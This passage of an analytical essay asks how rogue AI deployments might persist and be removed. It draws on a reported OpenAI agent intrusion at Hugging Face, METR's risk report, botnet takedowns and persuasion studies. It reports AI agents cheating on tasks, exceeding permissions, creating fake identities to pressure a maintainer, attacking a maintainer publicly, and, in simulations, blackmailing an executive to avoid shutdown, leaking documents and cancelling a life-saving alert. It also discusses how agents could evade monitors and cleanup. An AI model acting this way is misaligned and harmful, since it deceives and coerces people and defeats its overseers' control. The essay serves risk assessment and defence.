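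There is likewise no mention of agents trying to copy their own weights, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. Wijk and colleagues list twelve kinds of behaviour they searched for across all the transcripts, and seeking weights or money is not among them. Their investigation also stopped at 13 July, before agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI would probably have reported any attempt to obtain weights that its staff found, but the outside investigators could not have confirmed that there were none.

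The models ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout. The agents used machines at Hugging Face and elsewhere to run commands and store files, but nothing in either report suggests that they ran a model there. When OpenAI ended a run, that agent stopped, no matter what credentials it had collected. In this sense the agents were never very hard to stop, even though they had broken into another company and taken over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

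OpenAI still took a while to be sure that everything had stopped, even though it owned the machines and had the whole company working on the problem. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models. It then found one more version with little traffic, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

The agents could have become more independent by using credentials differently. Some of the credentials they took from Hugging Face were for cloud accounts, which can provide compute. Whether an agent could have run a model on one unnoticed would have depended on the account's permissions and how closely its owner watched the bill. The incident provides no evidence on this, because the agents were pursuing a test score and already had the compute they needed.

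### Comparison with human attackers

Anyone who investigates human intruders would recognise most of what the agents did. OpenAI compares their behaviour to coordinated attacks by traditional hackers, and its advice to other organisations begins with long-standing precautions such as limiting what each account can do, keeping systems separate and using strong authentication. The agents were unusual mainly in their number and speed. Few criminal groups could put 700 members to work on one target over a weekend, and even fewer could share each discovery with all of them within minutes.

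Human attackers could also gain access by taking over an AI tool that a company has installed. The tool has whatever access its owner gave it, so attackers who control it may not need to steal a separate credential. Companies usually keep lists of which employees can move money or read customer data, and remove people when they leave. These lists also need to include AI tools, with a named person responsible for each tool and a way to withdraw its access within minutes.

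## Can an AI keep running once people look for it?

An AI agent can run for a long time if nobody checks what it is doing. Surviving a search is harder because the searchers can compare records, ask who started each job and shut down whatever nobody can explain. Once a company starts looking, it may stop an agent within hours, even one that has run unnoticed for weeks.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

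The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public details METR could publish.

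METR organised its evidence by means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It then asked whether agents had enough of all three to start a rogue deployment, and how much opposition such a deployment could withstand.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the tasks, or appear to have finished them. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers careers and AI risk, describes some cases. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one difficult programming task. In another case, the model was told to use GPT-3.5 through an account that had no credit left, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead.

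Agents usually work within a compute limit, so extra compute would often help them finish their tasks. 80,000 Hours regards this as the main reason an agent might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. If an agent started a rogue deployment to get a task done, the deployment might well end when the task did.

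METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found weaknesses in its monitoring. He still estimated that a Claude model working against the company would get caught within a few days, or weeks at most, because it would have to take many actions to achieve anything.

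The arithmetic supports Rein's reasoning. If a monitor catches a fraction *p* of harmful actions, and each action has an independent chance of detection, then the probability of taking *n* actions without an alert is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a monitor catches only 2% of an agent's actions, the agent has a 13% chance of completing 100 actions unnoticed and a 0.6% chance of completing 250. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each action has an independent chance of being caught. If nobody monitors a particular kind of activity, an agent can repeat it indefinitely without raising an alert.

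Agents could obtain roughly as much compute as the person they were working for, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. The table gives METR's conclusions for each level of countermeasure.

| What the deployment faces | Could it hold out in early 2026? |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the agent's user | Plausibly, if it was small |
| An active investigation by the company | No, if it was of significant scale |
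| A high-priority effort to shut it down | No |

A small deployment could still include many agents. According to 80,000 Hours, a deployment at Anthropic that nobody was watching might have had enough compute for about one copy of a frontier model, and one copy can serve dozens of agents at once.

### The missing abilities

When progress was easy to verify, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. But METR found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

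80,000 Hours attributes the difference to feedback. Current agents do well when they can try something, quickly see whether it worked and try again. Hiding offers few such chances, because an agent that has aroused suspicion may not find out until somebody shuts it down. Developers also find it harder to train models for tasks with so little feedback.

In tests, agents made mistakes that a competent person would probably have avoided, such as giving incoherent justifications and attracting attention by checking whether their sabotage had worked. Rein wrote 32 strategies for acting undetected, half of them effective, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. Agents also showed poor judgement in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.7 made no money in four attempts at a task that gave it $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions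 to make as much money as possible.

Investigators looking for an autonomous AI can compare transcripts, command histories, cloud logs, bills, network traffic and records of credential use. Different systems produce these records, often automatically. To stay hidden, the AI would have to keep all of them consistent with one innocent explanation, and a single contradiction could expose it.

### Since March 2026

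METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a second assessment covering several companies, but its other recent work gives some idea of what has changed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results on publicly available models. Models continued to improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, but their judgement still lagged, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks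 are only loosely related to hiding from a security team, but the results suggest that the general weakness METR saw in the spring remained in November.

Two other METR publications concern Anthropic alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies entirely on the company's own internal report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much more access, but it covers how far AI speeds up research. Neither replaces a new test of whether agents could keep running once people look for them.

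The July attack on Hugging Face was a partial test. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment. They kept running through weeks of warning signs and one clean-up, but could not prevent a shutdown once OpenAI made a serious effort. This is roughly what one would expect from METR's conclusions in the spring.

### What the companies could withhold

METR's agreements let each company leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the release of non-public information. The public therefore can't tell whether another company started and then withdrew. A company with worrying results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may not be typical of the industry.

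Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. It was reluctant to contest many redactions because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

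These limits affect the details more than the main conclusion. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But readers have to trust METR on that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra, who led the METR report with Hjalmar Wijk, also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control.

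By November the problem had worsened in at least one respect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in the assessment of research speed, although METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

### How long human intruders last

Security firms have for years tracked how long human intruders go undiscovered, usually as dwell time, the number of days between entry and discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's security consultancy, puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

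The figure varies a lot with who discovers the intrusion. In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself, which took about nine days according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 34%, an outside party alerted the organisation, and the median was 25 days according to a summary of Mandiant's findings on longform.social. In the remaining 14%, the attackers revealed their presence themselves, often to demand a ransom.

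An AI that wanted to keep running would have no reason to announce itself. Excluding intrusions that the attackers announced, organisations found about 60% themselves and learned of the other 40% from outsiders. A company that checks only its own alerts and has nobody assigned to answer outside warnings could easily miss a large share of intrusions.

Spies are a closer comparison to an autonomous AI than ransomware gangs are, because they also try to stay in the networks they enter. In 2025, intruders in espionage cases went undetected for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who trick companies into hiring them and then use the accounts they are given. An AI agent working inside its developer's network would be in a similar position to these workers, since much of its access would be legitimate.

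Rein's estimate of days, or weeks at most, for a rogue Claude model is close to the ordinary median and far below the median for spies. This fits METR's finding that the agents of early 2026 were poor at stealth. If models become as good at hiding as professional spies, months would be more realistic.

These figures are an imperfect base rate for human intruders. They cover only intrusions that someone discovered and Mandiant investigated. They also stop at discovery, before anyone has removed the intruder. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

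The longest-lasting intrusions relied on devices that nobody monitored. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes how espionage groups hid a program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment such as routers, much of which cannot run ordinary security software. BRICKSTORM routinely survived restarts and standard clean-ups, and Mandiant estimates that it went undetected for 393 days on average. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so one that discovered an intrusion after 393 days would have no record of the first ten months, including how the intruder got in.

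### Two botnet takedowns

Dwell time ends when somebody discovers the intruder, but removal can take much longer. The best evidence on large-scale removal comes from botnets, networks of infected computers and other devices that criminals control remotely.

Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole banking details and developed into a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries shut it down in an operation coordinated by Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's police and judicial agencies. *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021) describes how they took over at least 700 servers. According to NetSec.news, police arrested two people they believed had important roles in running the botnet. Cryptolaemus, a group that tracked Emotet, had helped map it.

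The authorities then used the network to send the infected computers an update that would remove Emotet on a set date, as ThreatDown's *TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead* explains. Germany led the removal, which took place on 25 April 2021. The takedown was unusually thorough because it dealt with the control servers, the infected machines and some of the people involved.

Emotet returned on 15 November, with new control servers and help from another botnet, TrickBot. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports no new Emotet activity between the takedown and the return, apart from leftover emails in the first weeks. By early 2022 it was a prominent threat again, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The authorities had removed the copies, but the malware's code still existed, and they had not arrested everyone who could use it.

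BadBox 2.0 was harder to clean up because it ran on cheap consumer devices, including many internet-connected televisions and streaming boxes. Some devices were sold with the malware on them, while others downloaded it when their owners first switched them on or installed an infected app. BadBox 2.0 was the successor to a botnet that defenders had disrupted in 2023.

No single organisation could reach all these devices, so Google, the security companies HUMAN Security and Trend Micro, and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation worked together. Shadowserver took control of several internet addresses that infected devices contacted for instructions, so that the devices contacted Shadowserver instead. This cut off nearly 500,000 devices, almost half of the botnet known at the time. HUMAN Security later put the number at over a million.

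A million devices may have been only about a tenth of the botnet, since Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the number of compromised devices at over 10 million. The two counts may not be comparable, because one could include every device ever infected and the other only those active at the time. SecurityWeek judged that complete disruption was not yet possible, because new devices were being infected before they reached their buyers. In January 2026, the FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind the botnet, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

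Even the devices that Shadowserver cut off still had the malware on them, and they were harmless only as long as they could not reach the criminals' servers. Owners had little reason to remove the malware, because a television used for fraud can still work normally.

Large numbers make complete removal difficult even when defenders are very good at finding copies. Suppose a clean-up finds each copy with 99% probability. The chance that at least one of *N* copies survives is

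1 − 0.99ᴺ,

which is about 10% for 10 copies, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. A second, equally good search would reduce the figure for 100 copies to about 1%, if the survivors had not multiplied in the meantime and were no harder to find. In practice they probably would be harder to find, because the first search would have removed the most obvious copies. A company can realistically hope to remove every copy of a small rogue deployment, but the same effort against a large one would probably leave something behind.

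### How an AI differs from malware

An AI agent and a piece of malware both need a machine whose owner doesn't watch it closely, and both can return if defenders miss one copy or one working credential. Removing either from many machines requires companies and governments to cooperate. Past efforts to remove botnets are therefore a reasonable guide to how long that cooperation takes and how seldom it is complete.

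The AI's most important advantage over ordinary malware is that it can adapt, whereas malware does what its authors programmed it to do. When the authorities took Emotet's servers, the infected computers could not replace them, and people had to rebuild the botnet over the following months. A capable agent could try to find out why it had lost access and look for another way to continue, within minutes and without waiting for an author. The METR results suggest that agents in early 2026 would often have done this badly, and some of the agents that lost access to Hugging Face in July simply waited.

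Some malware already uses a language model to adapt. Kutscher mentions two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that send requests to a model while they run. If the model belongs to a company that can identify these requests, the company can refuse them. The malware can then no longer adapt, though it may remain on the machine.

An agent that carried its own weights would not have that dependence. It also would not need instructions from a central server, so the method that worked against BadBox 2.0 would be much less effective. Defenders could still cut off its communications, but each copy could keep acting alone. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers expect small-device replicators to be hard to shut down.

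A capable AI model is harder to hide than ordinary malware because it is much larger. The BRICKSTORM malware lasted so long partly because it fitted on equipment with very little storage. A capable model could not run on such equipment, and the machines that can hold one mostly belong to organisations that might notice it in their records or bills.

An agent also can't adapt while it is inactive. Malware can wait on a disk for months, using no processor time, until a set date or a signal from its operators. A model's weights can sit on a disk too, but the model can't detect a search or respond to one unless it is running. To keep checking for searches, it has to keep using compute, which might reveal it. It could leave a small conventional program to check instead, but that program would be no more adaptable than other malware.

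Defenders have to look for different evidence when searching for an AI agent than for ordinary malware. Security software can often recognise known malware by features of its files, but an agent can write new code for every machine. Kutscher recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead of fixed signatures, because human attackers already change their tools quickly. This approach is well suited to detecting AI agents, since an agent can change its code much more easily than it can reduce the memory and computing its model needs.

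### Persistence in the three settings

Inside the developer's own network, an agent persists by looking like authorised work, and it may survive the removal of one job if it has started others. The company can stop every job that nobody can account for or, in an emergency, stop all jobs. Either step would be expensive, and staff may hesitate to take it, but a rogue agent would have great difficulty surviving it.

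A company can lose this advantage if the agent controls the systems administrators use to shut things down. Mandiant has seen human attackers lock defenders out of their own emergency accounts, and it recommends keeping the most powerful administrative systems separate from everything else. The weights also need protection, because an agent that copied them elsewhere could survive a complete shutdown. 80,000 Hours reported that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known one.

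On rented or hacked machines, an agent persists only while an account stays open or an owner fails to notice. The developer may be the first to learn that one of its models is running outside its systems, but only the machine's owner can remove it. Clean-up then has to wait until the owner is notified, which takes longer than if the owner had found the agent itself. An agent with machines at several companies would gain more time if those companies acted one after another, because it could use its remaining machines to replace the ones it lost. The authorities avoided this problem with Emotet by taking over its servers in a coordinated operation.

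If the AI is an open-weight model, removing every running copy does not prevent it from returning. Emotet is the closer precedent, since its code and some of its operators survived the takedown. Other people will also be running the same model lawfully, so defenders have to identify the AI's copies by what they do, because finding the weights on a computer isn't enough. If the copies run on household devices, defenders also depend on manufacturers and owners who may never act, as with BadBox 2.0.

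## What could human helpers add?

The owner of an infected television box can keep malware running without doing anything, but somebody who wants an AI to keep running can do much more. People have legal identities, so they can sign leases, open bank accounts and pass identity checks. They can also plug in a computer, repair it or move it to another building. An employee can approve a payment or grant access to a system, and colleagues will usually accept the decision because of the employee's position.

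People can also protect an AI from shutdown. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. OpenAI could have kept the model switched off, but it had a commercial reason to bring it back.

Helpers differ in how much they know, which affects what might make them stop.

| Helper | What they know | What might make them stop |
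|---|---|---|
| Willing ally | Others want the AI shut down | Legal consequences, or a change of heart |
| Hired worker | The job, but not who is behind it | Learning who the customer is |
| Deceived person | A false story | Learning the truth |
| Coerced person | What will happen if they refuse | Protection from the threat |
| Owner who refuses to switch the system off | Usually that it is an AI, though perhaps not all it does | A court order, or suppliers withdrawing service |

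### Hired workers

The best-known early case dates from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center was testing GPT-4. The model got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and gave a false reason for needing help. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the case showed that a model could mislead a worker, but not that it could find and hire one alone.

By 2026, an agent was openly managing staff at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, though the company formally employed them. An agent acting against its operators would have no company to employ people for it unless an ally provided one. It could more easily hire freelancers for small jobs, since many freelancers never meet their customers. A freelancer who gets clear instructions and prompt payment has little reason to wonder who the customer is. The freelancing platform and the payment company have a better chance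 of noticing something suspicious, because they can see all of one customer's orders.

North Korea's remote-worker scheme is the closest human parallel to an AI that relies on human helpers. The workers do their jobs from abroad under false identities, so they depend on people in the country where they claim to live. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get jobs at American companies. Federal agents had seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme affected 309 US businesses, used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million.

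One local helper therefore served workers at hundreds of companies. Each employer saw what looked like an ordinary remote employee, which helps explain why such workers often go undetected for months. But the evidence was much more obvious at Chapman's house. An AI that relied on one well-placed person would have the same weakness, because a single search could expose everything that person looked after.

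The comparison has limits because North Korea has trained staff, money and years of experience in recruiting people abroad. An AI would have to find a helper, pay them and rely on their silence. Chapman pleaded guilty, and helpers facing prison often have good reason to cooperate with investigators. But AI may already be making the human scheme easier to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers.

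### Persuading people

An AI without money might try to talk people into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. Both held text conversations with members of the public about British policy issues. The best human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

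The AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. None of the 318 estimates of individual people's persuasiveness exceeded the AI average.

A further experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that such small donations may not reflect how people make larger decisions. The objection is even stronger for helping an AI, since someone persuaded to give an extra 21 pence to charity might still refuse to hide a server from the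 police.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

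When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give. This fading would matter more if an AI needed someone to look after a computer for months than if it needed someone to approve a payment or hand over a password once.

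These participants had agreed to a conversation in which somebody openly tried to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more natural situation. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

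Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is also reassuring about recruitment, since an AI assistant trying to recruit a user would have to raise the subject openly to have much effect, and the user could then report it.

People are easier to steer when they don't already have an opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book with a chatbot's help. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of participants picked one, and only 17.9% detected the persuasion. Detection fell to 9.5% when the chatbot concealed its intent. An employee who approves routine technical requests may be more like these shoppers than like a voter with a settled view on economic policy. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked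 by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of participants in another study followed Claude's advice, and few acknowledged its influence. Following good advice is harmless, but approval from someone who relies on the AI may not be much of an independent check.

### From the laboratory to real targets

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI has shown in experiments has not led to real-world influence. Linch similarly gives more weight to AI's limited effects outside the laboratory, and puts its overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

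Researchers at the University of Zurich ran one experiment on people who didn't know they were part of it, using AI to argue with members of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) counts 34 undisclosed AI accounts and more than 1,500 comments, and the moderators learned of the study only after it had ended. Linch puts the accounts' success at the 98th percentile of the forum's users and notes that the AI invented personal histories, including one as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users are unusually open to persuasion, and people designed and ran the whole operation, but it still suggests that invented people can take part in an online community for some time before the moderators find out.

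In July 2026, an agent tried something similar without being told to. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing whether models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

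The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The other was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity, so these figures aren't a reliable guide to how often agents would behave this way elsewhere. The institute also doesn't know how far the Mythos agent believed the people were real.

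The agent was seeking help with its task, and nothing in the institute's account suggests it was trying to avoid shutdown. It behaved differently from the agent that vetoed a message to a real person in the Hugging Face attack, so defenders can't assume that agents will leave people alone. Security staff noticed the activity because data was leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

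Average persuasiveness matters less to an AI that needs only one helper, because it can approach a great many people. But each approach also creates a possible witness. Suppose each person independently agrees to help with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that the AI finds a helper before anyone reports it is

a ÷ (a + r).

If one person in 1,000 agrees to help the AI and one in 100 reports it, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is about 9%. Doubling the share who report would cut that to about 5%. An easy way to report strange requests is therefore valuable even if most people never use it, provided that somebody acts on the reports. OpenAI's slow response to its own warnings in the summer shows that this can't be taken for granted.

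### Blackmail in a simulated company

An AI might also try threats. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes an experiment on 16 models from several developers, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from the company's emails that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Five models from five developers blackmailed Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96%.

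In another scenario, an apparent competitor asked the agent for confidential plans. The agent faced no threat, but the company's new direction conflicted with its assigned goal. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. In a third, more extreme scenario, the agent could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved Kyle's life, and the models did so about 60% of the time on average. In control runs without a threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked information once.

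The obvious objection is that the researchers contrived the scenarios to leave the models few alternatives. Some emails showed, for example, that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib accepts that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The models may also have recognised that the situation was fictional. They misbehaved less often when they suspected a test, so Salib infers that they might behave worse in a real company. That is possible, but a real company would also give an agent many more options.

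The experiment measured only whether models would attempt blackmail. Kyle was fictional, so the experiment provides no evidence on how often a real executive would give in. A threatening email would also be a strong warning. The executive could show it to a colleague, and anyone with administrative access could then shut the agent down. Blackmail would be more dangerous if the agent had a copy running somewhere the company couldn't reach, because shutting down the original would not remove the threat.

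In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's later investigation of why its models did this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and barely covered agents using tools. They think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. Training it on examples of refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, while examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas, worked equally well.

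The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward have not blackmailed anyone in this test. Haiku's result is less meaningful than it seems, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 the same way, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet rarely blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The results for later models are more encouraging because Anthropic did not train them on those scenarios.

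The test may be losing its usefulness for other developers' models too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a repeat of the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several companies. The models clearly refused to leak files, but in the blackmail scenario some hedged or hit a length limit before they had finished refusing. The paper calls for harder, less widely known scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models from six developers. In their simulations, some agents coached people to disclose confidential information. In one run, GPT-5.5, working on a startup founder's laptop, found evidence that he was misleading investors. It passed the evidence to a lawyer, and later warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop. This shows that an AI could take true information to other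 people, who might have good reasons to side with it against its user. It doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers deliberately searched for striking failures.

Lynch and colleagues also recount a real case of pressure on a person. A maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts, rejected code from an agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It needed only somewhere to publish, not a secret to use against him. Because the attack was public, it also drew attention to the agent.

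### Owners who keep agents running

The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions and tools for personal use. People install such agents to handle email, write code or see what happens. An owner who leaves one running after complaints may be careless, curious or fond of it. Whatever the reason, outsiders can't log in to the owner's computer and turn the agent off.

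Early in 2026, the spread of these agents started a debate about self-spreading personalities. An agent's personality is largely a set of text files containing its instructions and memories. Different models can read the same files and behave broadly alike. Ten thousand words take up about 60 kilobytes, while the weights in Palisade's tests took up 119 GB, roughly two million times as much. A file that small is easy to copy and hard to notice in network traffic. If the text encourages agents or their owners to pass it on, the personality can spread without any model copying its own weights.

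People who took the threat seriously compared such a personality to a parasite that moves between hosts. If one company refused to serve it, it could switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one. Copies would also vary, and those better at spreading would become more common.

Sceptics replied that many kinds of replicator die out. They also argued that only a few companies sold access to models good enough for long, independent work, and that those companies could refuse requests from a personality they recognised. They considered open-weight models too weak to replace the companies' models. The point about replicators still holds, but the argument about access is less convincing now that open-weight models have improved so much. A small model that fits on a laptop may still be unable to keep the personality going without its owner's help.

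An owner can make up for much of that weakness. If the agent crashes, the owner can restart it, and if a company closes its account, the owner can open another. A backup of the text files is enough to restore the agent's personality, but not the access it had.

### Is a willing owner enough?

A willing owner can supply most of the other things an agent needs. The owner pays the electricity bill, holds the accounts and restarts the machine after a failure, so the agent needs no income or stolen credentials. If the agent runs an open-weight model on the owner's hardware, it doesn't need permission from a developer or cloud provider either.

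The AI would still need compute, and few individuals can afford much. Running a trillion-parameter model on two rented servers, at the $40 an hour estimated earlier, would cost about $350,000 a year. An ordinary enthusiast could run a much smaller model at home. A company or a government could run a large one for years, and would also have lawyers or police who could resist outside pressure.

An owner who willingly runs an agent can stop it at any time, but anyone else who wants it stopped has to deal with the owner first. If the owner is a known person in a country with working courts, a judge can order the machine switched off and police can seize it. That may take weeks, but nobody has to outwit the agent. Stopping the agent is much harder if the owner is anonymous, like the people behind BadBox 2.0, or has the support of a government.

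An agent that depends on one owner is also at risk if that person loses interest, runs out of money or decides that the agent has gone too far. To survive that, the agent would need a second helper, or compute and money that the owner didn't control.

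## Which resource matters most?

An AI can't do anything while it isn't running, so taking away its compute stops it at once. If it loses money, a credential or a human helper, it usually keeps running for at least a while. But an AI can sometimes replace a lost machine, and what it needs to do so depends on where it runs. Defenders deciding which resource to remove have to consider how much of the AI's activity would stop, how soon the AI could replace the resource, and which of its other resources depend on it.

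### What defenders gain by denying each resource

A rough measure combines the amount of activity with the time to replacement:

activity prevented = f × T,

where f is the share of the AI's activity that stops and T is the time until it resumes. Suppose revoking a shared password stops 80% of a group of agents, but they find another within an hour. The group loses the equivalent of 0.8 hours of its total work. Shutting down a fifth of the group's machines for a week would cost it 33.6 hours, or 42 times as much. The formula leaves out dependence between resources. If the agents also needed that password to start new jobs, revoking it would make lost machines harder to replace.

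In July, OpenAI's agents quickly regained some of what they had lost. They had internet access and a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting. Hugging Face faced a similar problem with persistence. In an interview with Ajeya Cotra, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the company's technical report on a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines, which deleting individual programs would not have stopped. Hugging Face wiped and rebuilt a core cluster, but by Patel's account the agents continued until something at OpenAI ended their runs.

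The ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence about each resource, not measurements. Each rating is an estimate of how much defenders would gain by denying an AI only that resource.

| Resource denied | Inside the developer | Rented or hacked machines | Open-weight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large: the jobs end at once | Large for each machine, but other copies continue | Large for each machine, but there may be many owners |
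| Money | Very small: the company pays | Moderate if rented, from the next bill; very small if hacked | Small if an owner pays |
| Credentials | Large if the agent can no longer start jobs | Large if they all go together | Small for a copy on a willing owner's machine |
| Persistence | Moderate: a stopped job stays stopped | Large for each cleaned machine | Moderate: anyone can install the model again |
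| Human helpers | Small to moderate: fewer approvals | Moderate: accounts in a helper's name close | Large if the helper owns the machine |

Compute is important in all three settings, but defenders' ability to cut it off varies a lot. A developer can end every job on its own cluster, while a cloud provider can act only on its own servers. If the AI runs on household devices, shutting it down may depend on thousands of owners who don't know it is there.

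Credentials matter most where the compute is already paid for, because permission to start jobs there is nearly as good as owning the processors. Money has the narrowest effect of the five resources, because it matters mainly to an agent that rents servers.

### Cotra's case for watching the AI companies

Cotra thinks the greatest danger is inside the companies that build the most capable models. Platformer reports that in late August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" through the AI company itself. She expects frontier agents to be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside a company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

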